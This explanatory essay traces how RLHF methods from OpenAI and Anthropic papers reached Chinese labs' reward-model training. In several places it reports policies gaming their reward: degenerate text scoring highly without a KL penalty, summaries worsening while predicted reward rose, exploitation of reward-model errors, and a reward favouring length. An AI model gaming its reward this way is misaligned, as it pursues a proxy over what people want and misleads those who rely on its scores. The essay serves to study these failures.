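Take an answer of 50 tokens that the reward model scores at 2.0, and suppose the policy has become 1.5 times as likely as the starting model to choose each token. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, so the 50 tokens add up to 20.3. Multiplied by 0.02, that makes a penalty of 0.41 and leaves a reward of 1.59. Now take a second 50-token answer with a score of only 1.8, whose tokens have each become 1.1 times as likely. Its penalty is about 0.10, so its reward is 1.70. The reward model prefers the first answer, but after the penalty PPO favours the second. (The penalty on the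 first answer may look small for a change that made the whole answer over 600 million times as likely, which is 1.5 multiplied by itself 50 times.)

The penalty is negative for an answer that the policy has become less likely to give, but its average over the policy's own answers can't fall below zero. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

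The penalty discourages the policy from giving nearly the same answer every time and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to write cheerful continuations without the penalty, it produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which their automatic measure of cheerfulness scored highly. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the reward model's predictions remained high. Eventually, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. The same problem had appeared in the 2017 experiments when nobody supplied new comparisons during training.

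A programming mistake in 2019 showed what the penalty does. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have led to gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural English. The contractors had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

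Ziegler and colleagues also gave the formula for the policy that would maximise the penalised reward exactly:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score. With β = 0.02, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another gets an extra factor of exp(0.1/0.02) = exp(5), or about 150. The ideal policy would therefore concentrate on a tiny number of top-scoring answers. Ziegler's policies were still clearly short of their ideal after two million attempts. InstructGPT's policy had about an eighth as many, so the length of its training probably held it back, as well as the penalty. The choice of β still mattered, since Ouyang and colleagues got the best ratings from contractors with values of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ones with 0 and 2.

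For their safety research at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train models that compose music and hold conversations.

### The alignment tax

PPO made the model worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and measured it with standard language tests. The table gives the 175B models' results on prompts without worked examples.

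| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: passage questions that need counting or arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The first three tests are scored by how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer. A longer answer can be correct and still overlap less, so some of the loss may be a matter of style. On DROP, most of the loss had already appeared in the model that had only been through SFT, so PPO wasn't responsible for all of it.

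The researchers' remedy was to keep practising the original task. While training with PPO, they also trained the policy to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data:

objective = average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer the policy wrote. They called this version PPO-ptx, and it is usually what they meant by "InstructGPT". As the last column shows, it recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It did little for DROP, although it came within two points of GPT-3 when the prompt included a few worked examples. Contractors liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO.

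Raising the KL penalty didn't fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, though it seems like a more obvious remedy because it also pulls the policy back towards an earlier model. The researchers tested this on the 1.3B model, using GPT-3 itself as the reference. They raised β to 100 times its usual value, which also lowered the reward a lot.

OpenAI's researchers cared about the alignment tax partly because it would affect adoption. If aligning a model makes it less capable, developers have a reason to use the unaligned one. A low tax removes that reason, whether a company cares about safety or only wants a better product.

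### What people preferred

The main evaluation used prompts from customers whose prompts weren't in the training data. Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure dropped to 71% when GPT-3 got a carefully chosen prefix of example questions and answers. Two of the researchers had held a competition to write the best prefix, so this was a fairly serious attempt to get good answers from GPT-3 without further training.

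The researchers also fine-tuned two separate copies of GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. Both are collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Tasks in these collections, such as sorting reviews into positive or negative, tend to have answers that a program can check. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

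On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and many more when prompted to be offensive. It did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

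InstructGPT also made some odd mistakes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it said the result couldn't be predicted accurately. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to favor it.

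Contractors who hadn't produced any training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the 40 who had. This suggests that the model hadn't simply learned the tastes of those 40 people, who also judged the results. But both groups came from the same companies, so they may not have been very different.

Fine-tuning took far less compute than training GPT-3. SFT for the 175B model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. PPO-ptx took 60, while training GPT-3 had taken 3,640. The researchers concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

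### Separating PPO from SFT

The most famous result is that contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, a model over 100 times as large. This shows that a small model with post-training can be more useful than a huge one without it. People often take it as a measure of how powerful RLHF is, but it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation. InstructGPT had been through all three stages and GPT-3 through none, so GPT-3 still had the problem we saw with the moon landing, which SFT alone does a lot to fix.

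To see what each stage added, we need to compare models of the same size. At each size, contractors rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prefix, then the SFT model, and the PPO models highest. At 175B, they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73% of the time, which is the best single estimate of what the last two stages added. There is no equally clear figure for SFT over plain GPT-3, but we can estimate one from the FLAN and T0 models. Contractors rated both above plain GPT-3 but preferred them to the SFT model only 27% to 30% of the time, so the SFT model would probably have beaten plain GPT-3 more than 70% of the time. On these numbers, SFT and PPO each made a large difference, and it isn't clear which made the larger one.

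The percentages aren't precise enough to divide the credit any further. The researchers rank the SFT model clearly above GPT-3 with a prefix, but InstructGPT won 73% of the time (±2 points) against the SFT model and only 71% (±4 points) against GPT-3 with a prefix, which would suggest that the prefix was at least as good as SFT. The figures may also come from slightly different tests.

Even the 73% isn't purely the effect of reinforcement learning. Nearly nine-tenths of the SFT prompts came from contractors, while all the PPO and test prompts came from customers, so the PPO model was trained more on the kind of request in the test. The last two stages also used far more human judgement than the first, and 12 times as much computing. As in the 2020 work on summaries, nobody tried putting the same effort into more and better example answers. The policy also started from a different model than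 the SFT model in the comparison. The two were similar, but the policy's starting model had gone through the examples only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in, though the researchers found that such choices made little difference.

OpenAI's later models offer another comparison between supervised fine-tuning and PPO. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-002 used only supervised fine-tuning, on human-written answers and on model answers that people had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used PPO with a reward model. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two, so this isn't a clean test either. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called the difference between them "modest". He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the world if OpenAI had trained it to imitate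 good dialogues. A commenter replied to his post that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That can't be right as stated, since ChatGPT also had SFT and a newer base model. But Christiano also seems to underestimate the effect of RLHF a little, if we take the InstructGPT numbers seriously. InstructGPT won almost three out of four comparisons against its imitation-trained counterpart, so it was noticeably better, at least to the people judging.

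### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, led the creation of ChatGPT, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods except for slight differences in data collection. OpenAI fine-tuned it from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022.

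The main difference between ChatGPT's training and InstructGPT's was that ChatGPT's data consisted of conversations. For SFT, OpenAI's trainers wrote both the user's side and the assistant's, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI also converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and mixed them with the new data. For the reward model, trainers chatted with the bot. OpenAI then picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times, in batches, much as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.

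OpenAI traced several of ChatGPT's faults to this training. The model was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, a bias that had already appeared with the Reddit summaries. It sometimes stated falsehoods confidently, and OpenAI said this was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Example answers could also mislead the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, not what the person writing the example knows.

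The announcement didn't give the sizes of the datasets or the reward model, or any training settings. Readers had to look for those details in the InstructGPT paper.

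## What was published and what Chinese teams took from it

The InstructGPT paper explained most of the procedure for anyone who wanted to repeat it. Ouyang and colleagues printed the formulas for the reward model's loss and for PPO, and put the settings and labelling instructions in appendices. They also reported that contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and made eleven yes-or-no judgements about it, such as whether it made something up or gave harmful advice. At first the contractors also judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, a problem other teams could avoid by reading the paper.

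OpenAI released samples of the models' answers but kept the weights (the trained parameters), the contractors' rankings and the customers' prompts private. Customers could send prompts to InstructGPT but couldn't download it. The comparisons OpenAI had published in 2020 covered only summaries. Another company could hire its own contractors, but it would have to select and train them, which OpenAI had been learning to do since 2019.

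Realistic prompts were harder to get. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Alibaba's first Qwen models, says that OpenAI gathered prompts through its own platform and that it was "not feasible for others to collect such data". That is a bit too strong, since any company with a popular chatbot receives plenty of prompts, though it has to have the chatbot first.

### Anthropic's assistant and its public comparisons

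Anthropic published an account of RLHF in April 2022, a month after OpenAI's. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training assistants with up to 52B parameters. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2017 paper at OpenAI, were among its co-authors.

Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It started from a model trained to behave as though a long prompt of invented conversations with a helpful assistant came before every user message. Crowdworkers chatted with this model about whatever they liked, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful"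 and "harmful" meant.

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly updates kept the comparisons matched to the current policy, as in the 2017 experiments. However, the labels were noisy: Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, well below the rate in OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. Anthropic also found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

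Several of the findings were useful to any company building an assistant. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, but a reward model could learn both from mixed data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic attributed some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to having asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful reply, which produced many examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a harmful request well. They advised others to have people pick the better reply instead.

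They also found that the alignment tax depended on model size. RLHF lowered the average score on standard tests for models with fewer than about 10B parameters, but raised it or left it unchanged at 13B and 52B. The first open chat models from Zhipu, Baichuan and Alibaba had 6B to 13B parameters, so their developers had some reason to expect a tax.

To see how far they could train a policy, the researchers split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy on one reward model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the first model's errors.

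Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and the harmlessness comparisons later. According to Anthropic's notes on the data, each line contains a pair of texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and the data is meant for research, especially research that can make models less harmful.

The paper also argues for sharing alignment data on safety grounds. It says that researchers can deal with the dangers of advanced AI only if they can check one another's results, and it expresses concern that companies would keep alignment data secret for commercial reasons. It acknowledges that people can use language models to do harm, but says "it seems that no such argument can be made for alignment data". A company that cared only about profit would have had little reason to give its comparisons away, so the safety motive probably affected what Chinese companies could get.

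The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a few paragraphs later the same researchers warn that RLHF could be used for censorship, fraud and misinformation. They also warn that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can reverse the training objective and train a harmful one. Doing that would require data showing which of two replies is more harmful.

### Preference model pretraining

Anthropic calls a reward model a "preference model", and one of its techniques was to pretrain this model on judgements from the web. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the technique a few months earlier. The same paper proposed the helpful, honest and harmless criteria that OpenAI adapted for InstructGPT.

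Careful human comparisons are expensive, but the web is full of judgements that people made for other reasons. Users vote on answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and on posts on Reddit. Wikipedia editors undo vandalism, which shows they preferred the earlier version. Askell and colleagues turned these judgements into pairs of better and worse texts. They trained a language model in the usual way, trained it to score these pairs, and then fine-tuned it on a smaller set of comparisons for the task they cared about.

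Simplifying the pairs first worked better. If answer A got more votes than answer B, they made two copies of each answer, one labeled "good" and one labeled "bad". They then taught the model to prefer "good: A" to "bad: A" and "bad: B" to "good: B", rather than A to B. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, reward models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained on the original rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was about 2 points. The researchers think this is because a model that has learned one website's ranking in detail has to unlearn part of it for a new task.

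For models with more than about 1B parameters, this kind of pretraining helped most when there were few human comparisons to learn from. That would appeal to a team that was only starting to collect comparisons in Chinese.

### Llama 2 and public code

In July 2023 Meta released its Llama 2 models with a long report on how it had trained the chat versions with RLHF. Unlike OpenAI, Meta let people download the weights, but it too did not release its human preference comparisons. Zhipu's first chat model was already out by then, so Llama 2 can only have influenced later ones.

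Developers had also published code for RLHF, but it was of limited use to a large company. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Zhipu and Tsinghua University trained ChatGLM, reports that almost all the open-source work used small models or adjusted only a small part of a model. The team built its own system from scratch.

### Baidu's chatbot before ChatGPT

At least one large Chinese company was drawing on the American papers before ChatGPT came out. *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2022), published three months before the launch, described Diamante, a method for making Baidu's chatbot more engaging.

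Baidu's annotators wrote conversations with help from the chatbot PLATO-XL, which had 11B parameters and was trained on social media comments. At each turn, PLATO-XL suggested seven replies, and the annotator could use one unchanged, revise one or write a new one. They used a suggestion unchanged only 18% of the time. The 6,838 conversations also provided preference data at no extra cost, because the annotator's final reply was presumably better than the suggestions, and a suggestion was usually better than a reply picked at random from the dataset.

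Baidu trained PLATO-XL to imitate the final replies and, at the same time, to give every reply a score s, using this loss:

loss = −⅓ [log σ(s_human − s_model) + log σ(s_human − s_random) + log σ(s_model − s_random)]

This is the InstructGPT loss for a ranking of three answers. But Diamante doesn't count as RLHF, because Baidu didn't use reinforcement learning. The finished chatbot generated several replies and returned the highest-scoring one.

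Crowdworkers rated how engaging the chatbot's conversations with itself were on a scale from 0 to 2. PLATO-XL scored 1.24. Training on the new conversations alone raised this to 1.60, and adding the preference scores raised it to 1.86.

Lu and colleagues cited InstructGPT and both Anthropic papers, and used a finding by Askell and colleagues to justify training on rankings. Evidently a Chinese company was willing to train a chatbot on preferences before it had seen ChatGPT. But Baidu left out the reinforcement learning, and we can't infer from one project how many others were under way in 2022.

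### What the Chinese reports say they borrowed

Of the later teams, Alibaba documented its borrowing most fully. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba wrote that they applied RLHF "following the approaches of" Ouyang and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues. They also drew on the InstructGPT paper when writing example conversations and, like OpenAI, mixed pretraining text into PPO to reduce the alignment tax. They formatted conversations in the style of ChatML, an OpenAI format that marks whether text is a setup instruction, a user's message or the assistant's reply.

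Alibaba took preference model pretraining from Anthropic. It tested its reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and on two sets of human judgements from OpenAI, one about summaries and one about the steps in mathematical solutions. It also divided its own comparisons as Anthropic had, into "base" data from models before RLHF and "online" data from models after it, and named the two sets Qwen Helpful-base and Qwen Helpful-online.

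Alibaba borrowed just as freely from work that had little to do with safety. Qwen's network is a modified version of Meta's LLaMA, and its token vocabulary started from one OpenAI released.

In *Baichuan 2*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) said less about their sources. They described their reward model's loss as "consistent with that in InstructGPT" and said their annotators had followed principles "similar to Claude". They also cited Anthropic on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They checked whether their safety training had made the models less helpful and found no sign that it had.

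Seven of the Baichuan 2 authors were at Peking University. One of them, Jiaming Ji, was the first author of BeaverTails, a safety dataset released under the name PKU-Alignment. Baichuan modelled its own safety test on BeaverTails. So some of Baichuan's knowledge of alignment came from Chinese alignment researchers.

In April 2024 Hou and colleagues called InstructGPT's procedure the "standard RLHF paradigm". They trained their reward model with the same loss and applied the same KL penalty. They asked annotators to consider helpfulness and harmlessness, which are Anthropic's criteria, as well as fluency, which covered problems such as mixing Chinese and English for no reason.

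All three teams still collected their own comparisons. Baichuan trained its reward model only on answers from Baichuan 2 models, because answers from public datasets and other companies' models didn't make it more accurate. Another drawback of Anthropic's data was that it mostly recorded the preferences of crowdworkers in the United States rather than those of Chinese users. Alibaba may have used Anthropic's data for pretraining (its report doesn't name the source of the pretraining data), but the only definite use was as a test. The published methods seem to have mattered more to these companies than the published data.

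### From the papers to the first chat models

| Date | What came out |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | OpenAI's InstructGPT paper |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant paper and helpfulness comparisons |
| August 2022 | Baidu's Diamante paper |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | ChatGLM-6B, Zhipu's first open chat model |
| July 2023 | Llama 2; Baichuan-13B-Chat, Baichuan's first open chat model |
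| August 2023 | Qwen-7B-Chat, Alibaba's first open chat model |
| September 2023 | The reports on Baichuan 2 and Qwen |
| April 2024 | Zhipu and Tsinghua's report on RLHF |

ChatGLM-6B came out a year after the InstructGPT paper but less than four months after ChatGPT. The other two followed within nine months of ChatGPT. This suggests that ChatGPT, more than the paper, set off the rush, and the teams' own accounts support this. Alibaba's Bai and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had sparked interest in building models aligned with human values, and Hou and colleagues dated the wave of work on RLHF from ChatGPT's arrival. Baichuan's date is weaker evidence because the company didn't exist when the paper came out.

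ChatGPT showed companies that an assistant was worth building, but they still needed the papers because they couldn't work out details such as a reward model's loss or the strength of a KL penalty from using ChatGPT.

The release dates also don't show when each team began using RLHF. Alibaba described the RLHF version of Qwen-Chat as an improved version of the chat model, and Zhipu's detailed account appeared more than a year after the first ChatGLM.

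### How much a citation proves

A citation shows that a team knew about a paper by the time it wrote its report. The team may have learned the method elsewhere, such as from public code, a blog post or a new colleague, and then cited the paper everyone cites. Teams can also cite the wrong source. Alibaba's Bai and colleagues credited preference model pretraining to Anthropic's 2022 paper, but the method in that paper came from Askell and colleagues.

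Matching formulas aren't strong evidence of copying either. Lu and colleagues didn't say where they got their loss function. They may have adapted it from InstructGPT, but anyone who applies the Bradley-Terry model to a ranking of three replies could derive the same formula.

The more convincing evidence is that Alibaba named and divided its comparisons as Anthropic had, although nothing about Qwen required it to. Together with the Qwen report's explicit statements, this leaves little doubt that Alibaba worked closely from the OpenAI and Anthropic papers. The evidence for Baichuan is weaker, since it consists mainly of two short remarks and a procedure that many others were using by September 2023.

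Counting citations would also divide the credit badly. Safety researchers would get too much credit when a team cites Ouyang and colleagues for RLHF, because the method includes a KL penalty and a formula that they had borrowed from others. They would get too little when a team trains its model on ChatGPT's answers and cites nobody.

A citation also can't show what a team would have done without the paper. Baidu's researchers had read about InstructGPT's reinforcement learning but chose a simpler method, which improved their chatbot considerably by their own measure. Other companies might have done something similar if nobody had published the details of RLHF.

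## How Chinese teams built their reward models

Zhipu, Baichuan and Alibaba trained their reward models in much the same way as OpenAI, but they chose prompts, generated answers and collected human judgements in different ways.

### Choosing the prompts

Zhipu listed the things users might want and made sure it had enough prompts of each kind. A classifier then rated whether each prompt had a clear purpose, made sense and was something a model could answer. Zhipu kept a request for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of under 5,000, but rejected the words "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" and a question about tomorrow's winning lottery number. It also removed very short prompts. This filtering probably made the annotators' work more consistent, but it left the reward model with few examples of how to handle the unclear and unanswerable questions that real users ask.

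Baichuan sorted its prompts into 6 broad categories, 30 narrower ones, and more than 200 even narrower ones. It wanted the categories to cover every kind of user need, and each category to have enough variety for the reward model to handle new prompts.

Alibaba classified its prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for diversity and complexity. Its researchers made the tags by having ChatGPT label the intentions behind each request in a large collection of public training data (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *#InsTag*). ChatGPT produced many near-duplicates, such as "information request" and "request for information". The researchers dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, leaving 8,541, and then merged variants in spelling and meaning, leaving 6,587. They measured a dataset's diversity by the share of all tags it covered, and its complexity by the average number of tags per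 request. Alibaba therefore relied on an OpenAI product to organise its prompts, as well as on OpenAI's published method.

### Generating the answers

Baichuan took its answers from Baichuan 2 models of different sizes, some trained only with SFT and others with PPO as well. Alibaba used Qwen models of different sizes and varied the sampling method, partly because clearly different answers are easier to judge. For ChatGLM, Hou and colleagues say in their introduction that both answers came from Zhipu's SFT model, but they later mention "various chat models".

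Training on other companies' answers hadn't helped Baichuan's reward model, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign of how consistent the Baichuan 2 models were with one another. A more general explanation is that a reward model scores only the policy's own answers during PPO, so training it on other answers may not help much.

An experiment at Princeton supports this. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The model trained only on the policy's answers was 66% accurate on those answers and 63% accurate on the public ones. The model trained only on public answers was 59% accurate on the policy's answers and 76% accurate on the public ones. This second model would have scored higher on an ordinary benchmark, but it was worse at training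 the policy.

Researchers at ByteDance and Fudan University in Shanghai were more optimistic about sharing. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) released a Chinese and an English reward model and said that both worked well across different models, which would save other developers the cost of labelling. This doesn't necessarily contradict Baichuan's finding, because a borrowed reward model can be good enough to start with even if borrowed answers don't improve one that a company has already fitted to its own models.

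### Instructing the annotators

Zhipu collected 221,866 comparisons. For each one, an annotator saw a prompt and two answers and made a single choice based on overall quality. The conversations averaged 2.4 turns and the answers 268 tokens. Zhipu later discarded ties, as well as cycles in which annotators preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Baichuan also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, on a five-step scale from "unsure" to "significantly better". Alibaba's annotators scored each answer using a standard guideline, and Alibaba formed pairs from the scores. This is efficient because scoring five answers can give ten comparisons. But two answers with the same score don't give a usable comparison, and the 2017 researchers had found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

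### Mistakes in the comparisons

OpenAI and Anthropic had both found that annotators often disagree. In the sequel to the Fudan paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for bad labels in Anthropic's public comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the difference over the ten models.

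For about a quarter of the comparisons, the average was below zero. On average, the reward models gave a higher score to the answer the crowdworker had rejected, even though they had been trained on the crowdworker's choice. Many other comparisons had averages close to zero. In one of them, a user wants help with a running routine, and both replies contain almost the same follow-up question.

The researchers then had GPT-4 judge a separate set of comparisons. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 comparisons with the highest averages, 54% of those near zero and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing.

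One remedy was to reverse the labels with the lowest averages. Another was label smoothing, which trains the reward model as if the preferred answer were, say, 90% rather than 100% certain to be better. The 2017 paper allowed for random answers for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models by running PPO without a KL penalty. With the original labels, the policy began to drift rapidly and erratically late in training, but with corrected labels it drifted steadily. GPT-4 also preferred the answers of the policies trained with corrected labels, mainly on harmful requests.

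Reversing labels by vote is risky, however, because ten reward models trained on the same data share many of its biases, and GPT-4 may share some too. If most crowdworkers like long answers, a careful annotator's choice of a short, correct one may look like a mistake.

Anthropic's data also had cruder faults. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) found comparisons in which the two answers were identical, one answer was empty, or the preferred answer was toxic. A company that collected its own comparisons could at least check for such faults as the data came in.

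### Keeping the scores steady

Alibaba started its reward model from a base model of the same size and pretrained it on comparisons before using its own data. Zhipu started from its SFT model. It found that the scores fluctuated a lot during training, so it added a term to the loss for each pair of answers:

r(x, y₁)² + r(x, y₂)²

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so both can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the loss. For a difference of 1, the added term is 13 if the scores are 3 and 2, more than 21,000 if they are 103 and 102, and only 0.5 if they are 0.5 and −0.5. The term therefore keeps the scores near zero. It also discourages very wide gaps, since without it a wider gap would always reduce the loss a little further.

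### Length bias

People tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that in three settings, most of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over SFT models. This makes it harder to measure what RLHF contributes, since some of the apparent gain in quality may just be extra text.

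Zhipu's remedy was to sort the comparisons into buckets according to the difference in length between the two answers. Within each bucket, it balanced the number of comparisons in which people preferred the longer answer against the number in which they preferred the shorter one. Here is an invented example with two buckets, balanced by discarding the surplus:

| Difference in length | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Kept of each |
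|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 tokens | 550 | 450 | 450 |
| 200 to 250 tokens | 320 | 80 | 80 |

Before balancing, a reward model that always chose the longer answer would be right in 870 of 1,400 cases, or 62%, which is about as accurate as some of the real reward models described below. After balancing, it would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The buckets matter because balancing the totals isn't enough. Suppose Zhipu had instead discarded a random 340 of the 870 comparisons that longer answers won. The totals would be equal, at 530 each, but the longer answer would still win about 195 to 80 when the difference in length was large, and lose about 335 to 450 when it was small. The reward model could still learn that much longer answers are better. Narrower buckets remove more of the bias, but very narrow ones may contain too few comparisons to balance.

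Even balancing the totals helps somewhat. *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, did this with Chinese comparisons that GPT-4o had labelled, and its reward model's accuracy on real users' requests rose from 74.3% to 76.8%.

Zhipu didn't completely remove the length bias. After PPO, the 32B ChatGLM's average answer grew from 306 to 380 tokens, though the 6B model's answers became slightly shorter. Some of the extra length may have been useful.

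### How accurate the reward models were

Zhipu tested its reward models on comparisons whose labels it had checked carefully. The 32B reward model agreed with people 65% of the time, and the 6B model 59%. Meta had reported about 64% for its 70B Llama 2 reward model, on different data. Zhipu's 32B reward model got only 68% of its own training comparisons right, which suggests that the labels were inconsistent or that the model couldn't learn the reasons behind them.

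Baichuan's results show where such mistakes tend to occur:

| How much better the preferred answer was | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

Baichuan's reward model was barely better than chance when annotators were unsure which answer was better, but right about four times in five when one answer was clearly better. Its accuracy would be 69% on a test with equal numbers of all five kinds of answer pair, and 58% on a test with only the two closest kinds. Because overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs in the test, we can't tell from the overall figures whether Baichuan's reward model was better than Zhipu's.

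Alibaba tested its reward model on seven sets of comparisons, once after pretraining and again after fine-tuning on its own annotators' judgements:

| Test data | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Helpful-base | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen Helpful-online | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful-base | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic Helpful-online | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.6% | 70.0% |
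| Stanford SHP (Reddit votes) | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| OpenAI mathematical steps | 70.6% | 70.5% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 12 and 8 percentage points on Alibaba's own data, lowered it slightly on Anthropic's, and hardly changed it elsewhere. General pretraining evidently hadn't taught the reward model everything Alibaba's annotators cared about. Accuracy was also lower on the "online" sets, perhaps because answers from models trained with RLHF were closer to each other in quality.

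### Why 65% can be enough

Hou and colleagues thought it noteworthy that a reward model could guide training at all when it agreed with people only 65% of the time. Part of the reason, as Baichuan's table shows, is that many of the mistakes are between answers of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one does little harm.

Training also averages over many answers. Suppose the policy sometimes answers the question and sometimes goes off topic, and the reward model scores the relevant answer higher 65% of the time. Over 1,000 such pairs, it will favor the relevant answer about 650 times. If its mistakes are independent, it will almost certainly favor relevance overall, so PPO will push the policy toward relevant answers. But averaging doesn't correct a bias such as length, where the mistakes all favor the same kind of answer.

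Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If one reward model gives a good answer 1 and a bad one −1, while another gives them 0.01 and −0.01, both rank the answers correctly, but the second gives the policy very little to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, however accurate its ranking is. In their experiment, a reward model with 66% accuracy improved a 2.8B policy faster than a perfectly accurate one whose scores they had moved closer together. (They used another reward model in place of human judgement, so "perfectly accurate" means that it agreed with that model.) Zhipu had already acted on a similar idea by removing, before PPO, prompts for which the reward model gave all the policy's answers nearly the same score.

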